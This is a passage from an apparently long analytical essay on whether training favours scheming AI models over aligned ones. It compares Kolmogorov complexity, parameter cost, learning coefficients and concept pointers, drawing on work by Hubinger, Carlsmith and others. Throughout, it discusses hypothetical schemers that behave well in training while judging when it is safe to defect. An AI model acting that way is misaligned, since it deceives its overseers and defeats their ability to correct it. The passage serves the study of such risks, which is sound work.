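If both lie on the limit, *b* cancels and the odds between them are 2^(*a* × gap). This is Hubinger's rule when *a* is 1, but when *a* is 0.1, a gap of ten bits gives odds of only 2 to 1. Nobody has measured *a* for a network that has goals.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity and small Boolean functions

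Nobody can compute K, so the experimenters mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity instead, a measure that comes from file compression. It is a count of the new patterns that appear as one reads a string from left to right. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 soon stops producing new patterns, while an irregular string keeps producing them.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a string of 128 bits specifies the function the network computes. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. All the functions that came up often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Extrapolating from the observed frequencies, they estimated that the most likely function is about 10^39 times as probable as the least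 likely.

They got similar results when they replaced Lempel-Ziv complexity with the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, or with measures of how easily changing the input changes the output. For a larger network that classified 1,000 photographs, they used an estimate of how densely its decision boundaries are packed, and again found that simpler functions were more probable. This agreement makes the bias less likely to be an artefact of one measure. But the measures agreed only roughly, and differed in which regularities they could detect. Changing the measure could easily reverse the order of two functions of nearly equal complexity, just as changing the machine can reverse the order of two goals.

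Lempel-Ziv complexity also misses regularities that K captures. A file compressor cannot shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them. An agent's behaviour might be similar, because a short planning rule can produce very irregular actions. In that case, a network's bias towards outputs with low Lempel-Ziv complexity would not be a bias towards agents with short descriptions.

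Another weakness of these early experiments was that something other than the networks' bias towards simple functions could have caused their good generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a way to vary the bias. In networks with a particular type of artificial neuron, a wider spread of initial weights weakens it. They trained networks with narrow and wide spreads on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and then tested them on the other 64.

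About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test. When the correct function was simple, the strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones. The strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the correct one, while the weakly biased networks usually learned a more complex one. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

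Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased networks, random weights produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so most of the functions produced were still complex. In the strongly biased networks, each function's probability fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so random weights were about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

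That cancellation casts doubt on Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest schemer with the simplest aligned model. The shortcut fails if the number of goals doubles with every extra bit, as the number of functions in these networks does. But the number of goals that would make a model a schemer may not grow that fast.

These probabilities concern random weights, but the simplicity argument is about training. In an earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) compare the two. To predict how complex a trained network's function would be, they took each level of complexity and multiplied the probability that random weights give a function at that level by the chance that the best functions there fit the training examples. They then trained networks from 1,000 different starting points, and the prediction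 matched the main trends. This supports the idea that SGD ends up roughly where random sampling would.

They also found that networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs generalised worse as the bias towards simplicity weakened, though these networks were too large for a full prediction. They couldn't make the bias much stronger than normal, so this work doesn't show how a network with a much stronger bias would behave. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from inductive biases that go well beyond simplicity.

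### Whether the bound is empty

Carlsmith suspects that the bound is close to vacuous because of the labels in that derivation. One can design such labels for any distribution over functions, so the bound seems to give us little information about the distribution that neural networks have. Mingard considers the result non-trivial, according to Carlsmith, who says he doesn't yet understand why.

The constant in the bound includes the length of the code that describes the distribution. Suppose a distribution gives half its probability to one patternless function whose shortest program is a million bits long. Any code that describes this distribution has to contain those million bits. The bound still holds, but the constant is too large for it to exclude anything of interest. By contrast, a fairly short program can completely describe a neural network with random weights, so the network can't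 give a high probability to a function whose shortest program is a million bits long. This is why the map has to be simple, a condition that Valle Pérez and colleagues argue neural networks satisfy.

So the bound is informative, but only for large differences in complexity. Code that sets up a network and draws its weights probably takes more than 128 bits. Every function in the seven-input experiments is a string of just 128 bits, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't rule out that any of them is probable. The experimenters therefore discovered a pattern in networks that the theorem alone would not have guaranteed. For the same reason, the theorem can't settle which of two goals is more probable when their complexities differ by ten bits.

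### Programs of any length, circuits of fixed size

Belrose and Hubinger argued in 2024 about whether any of this reasoning applies to neural networks. Belrose objected that Hubinger's version of the counting argument was about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Nobody can physically carry it out, and Belrose saw no reason why conclusions about it should hold for gradient descent, which works very differently. Developers fix the network's structure, its number of weights and the amount of computation per output before training, so gradient descent searches only for good values of the weights and never chooses between a short program and a long one.

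Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. Belrose asked what that would look like. The earlier line-fitting example, which used 1,000-bit programs, is one illustration. All the programs were the same length, but short descriptions still had an advantage because they left more bits free.

Hubinger also conceded that K is badly wrong about neural networks in some respects. He had chosen it because it is easy to reason with and captures some important facts about how networks generalise. He objected that the reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* matched no formalism. He compared a formalism to a program that checks proofs, which can catch mistakes in reasoning but not false assumptions. Belrose answered that an obviously wrong formalism is worse than none, and that the research on networks'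 bias towards low-frequency functions is rigorous and concerns real networks.

The networks in the Boolean experiments were circuits of fixed size, like those Belrose describes, and they still favoured functions with short descriptions. So a network's fixed size doesn't make description length irrelevant.

A network's fixed amount of computation is a more serious problem, because K doesn't count how long a program runs. A few lines of code can apply a scrambling rule a million times, and the result has low complexity however long that takes. A network with ten layers has only ten steps to do the same work, so it may need a vast number of weights or be unable to do it.

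This difference affects schemers in particular, since Hubinger accepts that they need extra computation, which K does not count. In a network with a fixed number of layers, extra steps of reasoning may need their own weights. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can reuse the same weights at every step, so it would need fewer extra weights. But K ignores any weights added for this reason, so it probably favors schemers more than SGD would.

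### How Kolmogorov complexity meets the five requirements

K meets the requirement that a measure can distinguish between models that behave identically in training, because we can apply it to a model's algorithm or to its outputs on every possible input.

Kolmogorov complexity also comes close to counting only what the goal adds to the world model. Conditional complexity is the natural way to express that requirement, and the chain rule shows why the world model's own complexity cancels. The remaining difficulties are the error terms and the assumption that a network has a separate goal.

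The definition avoids the prior if one fixes the machine before looking at any networks, because K is then independent of what training favours. But K depends on what training favours if one follows Hubinger's advice and picks the machine that best matches machine learning.

Some evidence suggests that training favours functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. Small networks are biased towards functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and SGD appears to inherit this bias. But those experiments measured whole functions with no goals, and Lempel-Ziv complexity, which they used as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, would miss much of what makes an agent's description short. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect very complex functions to be rare, though it doesn't show that training favours one goal over another because its conditional complexity is a few bits lower.

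K does worst on the requirement that a gap of a given size correspond to a preference of a definite strength. The formula for networks has an unknown factor *a* in the exponent and gives only an upper limit on the probability, so we can't assume that each extra bit halves it. The size of the gap, and even which goal is simpler, can also change with the machine used to define K. A gap of millions of bits might still be informative despite these problems, but a gap of ten bits is not a reliable guide to whether training favours the schemer.

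## Parameter cost: the weights a goal takes up

Carlsmith prefers a measure he calls "parameter simplicity" to Kolmogorov complexity, which describes a network through a program that plays no part in its training. An algorithm is simpler on his measure if the network uses fewer weights to encode it. It requires no choice of programming language, and it concerns the weights, which SGD adjusts. He admits that the notion is hazier than Kolmogorov complexity, and he leaves open how to measure it.

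### Whether a saved weight is worth anything

Carlsmith's main reason to expect training to favour parameter simplicity is that the model can use the saved weights to get more reward elsewhere. That only helps if weights are scarce, and large networks seem to have plenty to spare. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) points out that the effective size of a trained network is typically much smaller than its number of weights, which is one reason engineers can compress it. Saving a weight also doesn't increase reward until SGD finds another use for it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether Occam's razor applies to such oversized networks.

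Weights may become scarcer as training goes on. Urdshals and colleagues compressed Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training, and found that later copies mostly tolerated less compression than earlier ones. A model capable enough to scheme has presumably had a lot of training, so Carlsmith's argument may fit it better than a network early in training.

Training can also put pressure on weights when they aren't scarce. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it improves the score enough to offset the shrinkage. In some experiments on arithmetic, networks memorised their training examples and then, after much more training, switched to a rule that also worked on new examples. A participant in the *How likely is deceptive alignment?* discussion reports that the switch didn't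 happen without weight decay. The simplicity argument needs this sort of pressure, which can favour one solution over another even when both already fit the training data. But weight decay penalises the size of the weights rather than their number.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates the total size of a network's weights to K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function *f*. The theorem is about looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and it assumes that each weight has a fixed precision. When K(f) is very large, the smallest total weight size that lets such a network compute *f* is close to K(f) / log₂ K(f), in units of the smallest non-zero weight. Each weight carries a few bits in its value and many more in its position among all the possible connections. If the shortest program is a million bits long,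 the network needs about 50,000 non-zero weights, each of which stands for about 20 bits.

At that rate, a ten-bit difference between two goals corresponds to half a weight, which is far too small for the theorem to resolve. The theorem also describes the best network that exists, which SGD may not find. Musat adds that the usual random distributions over weights seem unlikely to reproduce the preference for short programs.

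### The honesty estimate

Carlsmith tries to limit how many weights a schemer could save. He considers a model with about a trillion weights, such as GPT-4, and assumes that it uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty. If it has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about

(1% × 1,000,000,000,000) / 10,000 = 1,000,000 weights.

Even if the simplest schemer's goal took a single weight, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 weights, or a millionth of the model. Carlsmith thinks this estimate is conservative. An unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, and if the model had that many concepts, the maximum saving would fall to about 20,000 weights.

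The division gives an average, so it limits how many weights honesty takes up only if honesty needs no more than the other concepts on the list. It also assumes that each weight belongs to only one concept. If concepts share weights, all ten billion could help to represent honesty. The estimate still holds if we count only the weights each concept adds to those the others use, since these additions can't total more than ten billion. The 1% is a guess, but even at 100%, honesty would take up only a ten-thousandth of the model's weights.

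The estimate is an upper limit on the number of weights needed to represent the concept of honesty. A schemer has this concept too, so the million weights cancel when the two models are compared. That leaves the weights needed to pursue honesty once the network can represent it. This number could be far smaller if a few weights are enough to connect the concept to the planner. (Carlsmith's separate estimate for this is at most 50.) It could also be larger than the number needed for the concept if the network's goals are a mixture of habits, because the network might then need different weights to apply honesty in each of thousands of skills.

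### What counts as using a weight

A network that multiplies its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*, can multiply by six with weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 12 and one half. It seems to use both weights, because changing either one alone makes the answer wrong. But the output depends only on their product, so the two can change together along a curve without affecting the output, and it would be just as reasonable to say that the network uses one parameter.

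Larger networks have many such curves, and they also contain weights that do nothing, such as those leading into a neuron whose output the rest of the network ignores. Counting the non-zero weights would include these. Deleting weights one at a time to see which matter would exclude them, but some weights serve more than one purpose. If a weight helps with both honesty and arithmetic, deleting it damages both, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to count toward each.

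### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, is a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the parameters give the same predictions. It replaces the count of weights with a volume. For a trained network, this is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss (error score) is within a small amount ε of the network's own. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes λ as a measure of the network's "effective local complexity".

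λ is half the number of weights if the loss rises quadratically however we change them. Each independent direction in which the weights can change without affecting the loss lowers λ by 1/2, so we can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. The network that multiplies by six has λ = 1/2, so it has one effective parameter.

Urdshals and colleagues illustrate the idea with two-weight models in which λ is 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The table gives simple loss functions with these values of λ, with both weights between −1 and 1.

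| Loss | Share of settings with a loss below 0.0001 | λ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.008% | 1 | 2 |
| a² | 1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| a⁴ | 10% | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, *a* still matters, but small errors in it do so little harm that it counts as only half a parameter.

The theory then uses λ to predict which solutions Bayesian learning favours. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over all settings of the weights and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how well it fits the data. The probability of a region around a solution depends on its free energy,

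F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where *n* is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. The lower the free energy, the more probable the region. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity.

Suppose one network has two perfect solutions, one with the loss in the table's first row and one with the loss in its second. After 10,000 examples, the data have more or less ruled out settings with a loss above 1/10,000, and the second solution has over 100 times as many settings left as the first. In the formula, which omits constant factors, the two solutions' first terms are equal and cancel. The odds in favor of the second solution are therefore *n* raised to the difference in λ, or 10,000^(1/2) = 100 to 1. After a million examples, they are 1,000 to 1.

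Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the formula to a simple misaligned solution that has a slightly higher loss than a complex aligned one. If the simple solution's λ is lower by 100 and its loss is higher by 0.001, a Bayesian learner favors it up to about 1.4 million examples and the aligned solution after that. A schemer that performs perfectly in training has no higher loss than the aligned solution, so more data of the same kind would only strengthen a preference for it.

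### Two ways to check brackets

Nobody has proved that SGD favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether λ could predict which of two algorithms SGD would learn when both fit the training data perfectly.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. A network can check the nesting or only count whether there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", on which the two rules disagree. Of 100 networks, most learned to count and some learned to check the nesting. Average accuracy across all 100 on the missing sequences was 31%.

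Wang and Murfet then looked for training examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. Correctly nested sequences followed by two extra closing brackets raised λ for the nesting rule and hardly changed it for the counting rule. When they added more of these and trained 100 new networks, all 100 learned to count. A second set of examples, meant to raise λ for counting, lowered it for both rules, but more for nesting. With those examples, average accuracy on the missing sequences rose to about 50%.

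In both cases, the networks shifted towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. This is better evidence for the argument's first premise than the experiments on random weights, because it comes from trained networks that behave identically on their training data. It isn't conclusive, since extra examples change other things about training besides λ.

The result also complicates Hubinger's claim that adding more trick examples can't prevent scheming. Both bracket rules classify the added sequences correctly, but adding them still changed which rule the networks learned.

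### Robust algorithms count as simpler

λ differs from description length, although in regular statistical models it depends only on the number of parameters. Daniel Murfet shows why in his 2024 essay *Simple versus Short*. He considers a machine that runs a program but may misread each symbol of its code with some small probability, and asks how quickly the output gets worse as that probability rises.

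A program that reads a symbol once and fails whenever it misreads it has a failure rate equal to its misreading rate, say one in a thousand. If it instead does the whole computation three times and takes a majority vote, it fails only if it misreads the symbol at least twice, which happens about three times in a million. The symbol can then vary more without doing much harm, so it adds less to λ. Of two equally long and equally accurate programs, Bayesian learning favors the one that corrects its errors, even though it takes longer to run. Murfet says it isn't known whether SGD does too.

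By the same reasoning, the weights that determine whether a schemer wants hydrogen or helium add almost nothing to λ. Both schemers behave well in training, so if a small change in the weights turns one into the other, the training loss stays the same. Hubinger makes a related point in his talk, that once a model is scheming, its score no longer depends on its goal, so only pressures such as weight decay still act on that goal. In an aligned model, the weights that determine the goal do count, because a change that makes the model pursue something slightly different from honesty can make its behaviour in training worse.

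On this measure, a schemer with a very complicated goal could be as simple as one that wants paperclips. This helps the case for schemers, but it means dropping the claim that their goals are simple. Many goals lead to the same behaviour in training, which lowers λ, and the counting argument starts from the same fact.

### Estimates for language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by disturbing the trained weights slightly and recording how much the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues checked such estimates against how far a network can be compressed. Their theory implies that a network with a higher λ needs more bits per weight to stay within a given loss. They rounded every weight in a Pythia model to one of a limited number of values, and reduced that number until the loss had risen by 0.5.

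They did this for models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). They left some stages out of these fits. Both quantities also tend to rise as training continues, and plotting the number of values against training time gives a similar curve. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the R² suggests, but it does show that the estimates are not just noise.

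The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the method's serious problems. The estimates also depend on the settings of the estimation procedure, so Urdshals and colleagues compare λ only between copies of the same model, with the same settings. Exact theory offers little help so far. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier method can give results far from the known values.

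### Whether scheming takes extra weights

The comparisons so far cover only the weights that goals take up. Carlsmith suspects that a schemer's extra reasoning may take up weights too, while Hubinger answers that it uses only extra computation.

Hubinger's answer is plausible for much of the reasoning. An aligned model that manages a company has to understand that satisfying a regulator now will help the company later, so it already has the machinery for pursuing one thing for the sake of another. A schemer only has to apply that machinery to its own situation.

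Other parts may need extra weights. A commenter on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* points out that a long-term goal is useless to a model that can't plan that far ahead. If every training task ends within a day, an aligned model may never need to weigh events that are years away, but a schemer does. Carlsmith notes that a schemer also needs to judge when it is safe to defect. It must do this well enough that it never defects by mistake during training. The weights behind these judgements have to be accurate, so they would raise λ as well as the raw parameter count.

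The order of a network's layers can increase the number of weights a schemer needs. Suppose the planning machinery is in layer 60 and the task machinery is in layer 40. If the schemer has to decide to cooperate before it starts on the task, it can't use the planner in layer 60 and may need a second copy in an earlier layer. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid this, so Hubinger's answer is stronger for such models.

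A schemer uses some of its computation to work out why it should cooperate, even when this reasoning takes no extra weights. Hubinger says that a model's size usually puts a hard limit on how much it can compute. On Carlsmith's account, simplicity is an advantage because weights saved on a goal can be used to get more reward elsewhere. If so, saved computation can be used the same way, and the schemer's extra reasoning puts it at a disadvantage.

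The same commenter also doubts that the schemer's goal saves any parameters. To do well in training, a schemer's planner must be able to refer to the training objective. If that takes extra structure, the structure adds to the schemer's parameter count. If the world model already contains a convenient reference to the objective, an aligned model can use that reference as its goal, which may then be as simple as the schemer's.

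Nobody has measured how many weights a model uses to represent its goal or to decide when to defect. But the smaller the schemer's advantage from having a simpler goal, the fewer extra weights are needed to cancel it. If a schemer's goal takes 50 fewer weights than an aligned model's, but deciding when to defect takes 51 extra weights, the aligned model is simpler overall.

### Parameter cost and the five requirements

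Whether training favours a low raw count depends on how scarce weights are. There is better support for the claim that training favours a low λ, from the bracket experiment and a theorem about Bayesian learning. But Urdshals and colleagues say that their theory can't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stages in which a model seems most likely to acquire long-term goals. The theory assumes that training examples are independent of one another, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's own actions affect what it sees next.

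A raw count of weights is defined without reference to the prior. The definition of λ comes close to referring to it, because λ measures how much of the space of weights a solution occupies, and a solution that occupies more space is more likely to turn up at random. Urdshals and colleagues give shorter codes to solutions that are "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias", which is nearly a definition of trivial simplicity. Still, the first premise remains a substantive claim, because researchers can estimate λ from a single trained network without knowing how often training produces that network, and SGD might not favour low values. But we can learn very little about λ from intuitions about whether paperclips are simpler than human values.

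Both versions can distinguish between models that behave identically in training. λ can do so even though it depends only on the training loss, because it reflects how nearby settings of the weights would perform.

Neither the raw parameter count nor λ isolates what the goal adds. The raw count can't separate out weights that the goal shares with other functions, and λ is a property of the whole network. Wang and Murfet describe a way to hold most of the network fixed and vary a single component, but this would work for a goal only if the goal were a component. Otherwise one would have to subtract the λ of an aligned model from that of a schemer identical in every other respect. Nobody has such a pair, and current estimates of λ are too crude to detect a difference of a few effective parameters.

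The two versions differ greatly on the last requirement. As a share of capacity, one weight in a trillion is negligible. But if training behaves like Bayesian learning on a billion examples, a gap of one effective parameter gives odds of about 32,000 to 1. Hubinger's ten bits would then correspond to two thirds of an effective parameter, and his 10,000 bits to about 670. These odds are unreliable for gaps as small as ten bits, because the full formula also has a term that could change them by a factor of about 20 and a constant that nobody has worked out for a large network.

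## Description length in the model's own concepts

A model capable enough to scheme already has concepts of honesty, reward and hydrogen. We can ask how much training has to add to make one of these concepts the model's goal, instead of how complex the concept itself is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this quantity "description complexity given a good world model". It resembles conditional Kolmogorov complexity, except that the description uses concepts the network has already learned instead of a programming language that somebody chose.

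Measuring description length in the model's own concepts changes which goals look simple. Predicting the next word of a text takes an enormous amount of knowledge, but once a model has that knowledge, the goal of making few errors adds almost nothing to the description. "Satisfy human preferences" stays complex even for a model with a perfect picture of the world, because the model still needs a rule for computing preferences from the basic facts. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to those preferences, but specifying where they are in its world model may still take many bits.

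A goal must also cover situations that never came up in training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes each goal as a camera pointed at part of the world. A paperclip maximiser has a camera that counts paperclips, and a model that aims to predict text might have one that records what certain websites published between 2015 and 2022. The predictor needs a rule for unusual cases, such as when several sources could have produced the same text. A schemer can work out a suitable rule whenever it needs one, but it still needs a camera for its own goal, so the comparison depends on which camera takes longer to describe. The schemer has one clear advantage, because it can use whatever notion of a paperclip it happens to have, while an aligned model's camera has to agree with its trainers' wherever training tests it.

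### The cost of pointing

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, someone asks Hubinger whether a model could simply point at the reward signal. He answers that it might, but that "the reward signal" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the contents of some transistors, and either is usually complicated to specify in terms of the agent's environment. He expects the simplest target to be something "directly in the model's ontology", the set of concepts it uses to represent the world, and gives humans as an example. But a pointer to humans can also go wrong. It might pick out whatever one person says, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. Varied training would eventually include cases where these differ, and the model would do badly whenever its pointer picked the wrong one.

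Carlsmith doubts that complex concepts are harder for a model to point at. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfection and impermanence. Even if *wabi-sabi* takes far more parameters to represent, a model that has both concepts might pursue either one through something like "go for that", with only the reference of "that" changing. SGD may also be able to reuse many of the parameters that represent a concept to make that concept guide behaviour. He therefore finds it very plausible that pursuing a complex goal takes extremely few extra parameters.

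### The concept list in bits

To show how pointers could differ in length, Carlsmith imagines that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list and that its goal is just the number of a concept on that list. Lower numbers take fewer bits to write. He puts the specified goal at location 12,634 and reward on the current task at 35,364. (He classifies a model that wants such reward for its own sake as neither aligned nor a schemer.) If at least one concept at locations 1 to 100 would motivate scheming, a pointer to it is shorter than a pointer to either of the other two.

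Carlsmith doesn't convert these locations into bits, but we can do so by assuming that a pointer to location *n* takes log₂ *n* bits and that the schemer's goal is at location 100, the least favourable of the hundred.

| Goal | Location | Pointer | Extra bits compared with the schemer | Odds in favour of the schemer | Extra share of a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer's goal | 100 | 6.6 bits | – | – | – |
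| Specified goal | 12,634 | 13.6 bits | 7.0 | 126 to 1 | 1 in 143 billion |
| Reward on the current task | 35,364 | 15.1 bits | 8.5 | 354 to 1 | 1 in 118 billion |

The odds are based on the assumption that each bit halves a model's probability, and the shares are based on the assumption of one parameter per bit. With this code, the odds equal the ratio of the two locations, so moving the schemer's goal from location 100 to location 1 would multiply the odds by 100.

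The choice of code also has a large effect on the odds. One code could use the same number of digits for every location, padding small numbers with zeros. All pointers would then be the same length, and the schemer would have no advantage. Another could write each number in binary, with a string of zeros in front to mark its length. The three pointers would then take 13, 27 and 31 bits, and the odds would rise to about 16,000 to 1 and 262,000 to 1. All three codes describe the same list, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles what a network does.

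Carlsmith also gives a rough upper limit on how many parameters a schemer saves. Suppose the model has 2^50 (about a quadrillion) concepts that could become goals. Each could have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the pointer to the aligned model's goal is about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith expects the details to get tricky and doesn't try to work them out.

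The limit is reassuring only if the gap's importance depends on its size relative to capacity. If each bit halves the probability, a 50-bit advantage favours the schemer by about a quadrillion to 1. The assumption that the aligned goal is average also matters, because short pointers are scarce. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most 2^*k* items can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. In a list of 2^50 concepts, no more than one in 1,024 can have a pointer of 40 bits or fewer. The specified goal, at location 12,634, is therefore very near the front. If it were in the middle, the odds in favour of the schemer's goal, at location 100, would be 5.6 trillion to 1.

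The simplest goal in a class is also a poor guide to the class as a whole, because the number of goals on this list doubles with each extra bit of pointer length. The first 100 locations hold only about 15% of the total probability. If nearly every concept could motivate scheming, most schemers would have goals much further down the list, and the case for expecting schemers would rest mainly on the counting argument.

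### Objections and replies

No one has shown that simpler concepts take fewer bits to point to. Carlsmith imagines a list in which pleasure is the 15th concept and takes 23 parameters to represent, while *wabi-sabi* is the 125,355th and takes 10,000. This assumes that a network would order its concepts by size, which needs an explanation. Even if it did, the two pointers would differ by only 13 bits, while the concepts themselves differ by 9,977 parameters.

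A defender of the simplicity argument can drop the claim that more complex concepts need longer pointers. If some concepts have shorter pointers for any reason, a schemer can have whichever suitable goal has the shortest one, while an aligned model has to have the specified goal. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the argument if we consider only the finished models and not how training reached them. But in this version, the intuition that paperclips are simple and human values are complicated isn't evidence about which goal has the shorter pointer, because that intuition is about the concepts. The schemer's only remaining advantage is its wider choice of goals.

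"Do what training rewards" might also be a short pointer, since a schemer needs something like it to play along with training. If the phrase were at location 50 on Carlsmith's list rather than 35,364, it would be twice as likely a goal as the schemer's at location 100. This objection counts against schemers, but it doesn't show that training produces aligned models, because the model might pursue reward for its own sake rather than the specified goal.

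Hubinger answers that the phrase has many readings and that a stored pointer commits the model to one of them. When a schemer learns that its trainers meant something else, it changes its behaviour immediately, because it never cared about any particular reading. A model with a stored pointer keeps following the old reading until training corrects it. This is a good reason to think that an accurate pointer takes more bits than the phrase suggests, but we still don't know how many more. A defender might add that a very compact world model would store only something like the laws of physics and derive people and computers as it ran, so it would have no ready-made concept of reward to point at. Language models seem unlikely to work this way, since they appear to store many human concepts.

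The list also leaves out how long a goal lasts. A model that wants gold coins only on the current task has no reason to scheme, while one that wants them forever may. Hubinger calls the change from the first goal to the second a short and simple modification. If that change takes five bits, the odds of 126 to 1 fall to about 4 to 1. If instead an unlimited goal is the default and confining it to the current task takes five bits, the odds rise to about 4,000 to 1 when the specified goal needs confining.

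Finally, the comparison assumes that the model stores its goal separately, and it relies on a guess about how the world model encodes concepts. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on the idea of pointers, and is even more doubtful about databases. His more general claim is that some concepts may take fewer parameters to repurpose than others, which could be true even in a network whose goals are a mixture of habits. But making honesty a goal in such a network might mean changing thousands of habits, and a list of concepts wouldn't show how many parameters that would take. We would have to measure it, for example by fine-tuning a pretrained model.

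### Goals as circuits

Researchers who study the insides of networks offer a more concrete way to count. They look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together perform some task. A circuit can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are parts of the network, such as neurons or learned features, and whose edges are the connections between them. The graph for a goal would include the features that represent its target, the parts that score plans, and the connections through which those features affect the scoring. To compare two models, one would draw this graph for each, cross out everything the graphs share, and count what remains.

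Suppose the schemer's plan-scoring machinery has one edge from the concept of hydrogen, and the aligned model's has one edge from the concept of the specified goal. Each graph contains one edge that the other lacks, so neither goal is simpler. The goals differ in complexity only if one requires more edges than the other. For example, an aligned model whose goal combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness might require three edges, while the schemer requires one.

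How much those two extra edges matter depends on how we convert them into bits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) points out that specifying which of a network's *N* parameters are nonzero takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of nonzero parameters times log *N*. In a model with a trillion possible connections, specifying the position of one edge takes about 40 bits, so two extra edges would take about 80 bits and give the schemer odds of about 10^24 to 1. At Carlsmith's rate of one bit per parameter, the same two edges give odds of 4 to 1.

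The length of a description also depends on how accurate it has to be. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines the best explanation of a network as the least complex one that is faithful to within a threshold the user sets. Without a threshold, any part of any network could be described very briefly as "a mathematical function".

### Splitting a network into components

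The most direct attempt to measure description length inside a network is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It looks for components that are individually simple, and tries to use as few of them as possible to reproduce the network's output on each input. The ideal version minimises

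bits per input = A × log₂ C + α × R,

where C is the total number of components, A is the number active on that input, and R is their total rank. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can carry information along.) Naming an active component takes log₂ C bits, and each unit of rank takes α more.

With 1,024 components and α = 8, describing two rank-one components takes 36 bits whenever both are active. If they are always active together, merging them into one rank-two component shortens the description to 26 bits. The researchers choose α, which determines what counts as one component. The whole network merges into a single component when α is zero, and every component has rank one when α is very high.

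The formula doesn't count the bits needed to store the components, much as the simplicity argument doesn't count the bits needed for a shared world model. But the formula uses the same number of bits, log₂ C, to name any component. If pointing to a goal only required naming a component, every goal would have the same description length.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct components they knew. One network represented 40 input features in 10 dimensions. The components APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is perfect), but were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function. APD made more of these mistakes when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

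APD took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a more robust method that needs less compute, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended that method to small transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a further version to a language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition had about 10,000 working subcomponents, each of rank one, and the model used 205 of them on average at each position in a text. By the APD formula, it takes about 13 bits to name one subcomponent and about 2,700 bits to name all 205.

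These numbers describe an approximation of the model. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents their method marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

### Six parts or 150

One of their examples shows how much a circuit's size depends on the test it has to pass. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the fewest subcomponents that would preserve this prediction with all the others switched off, and found that six were enough. With only those six active, the probability rose to 0.895.

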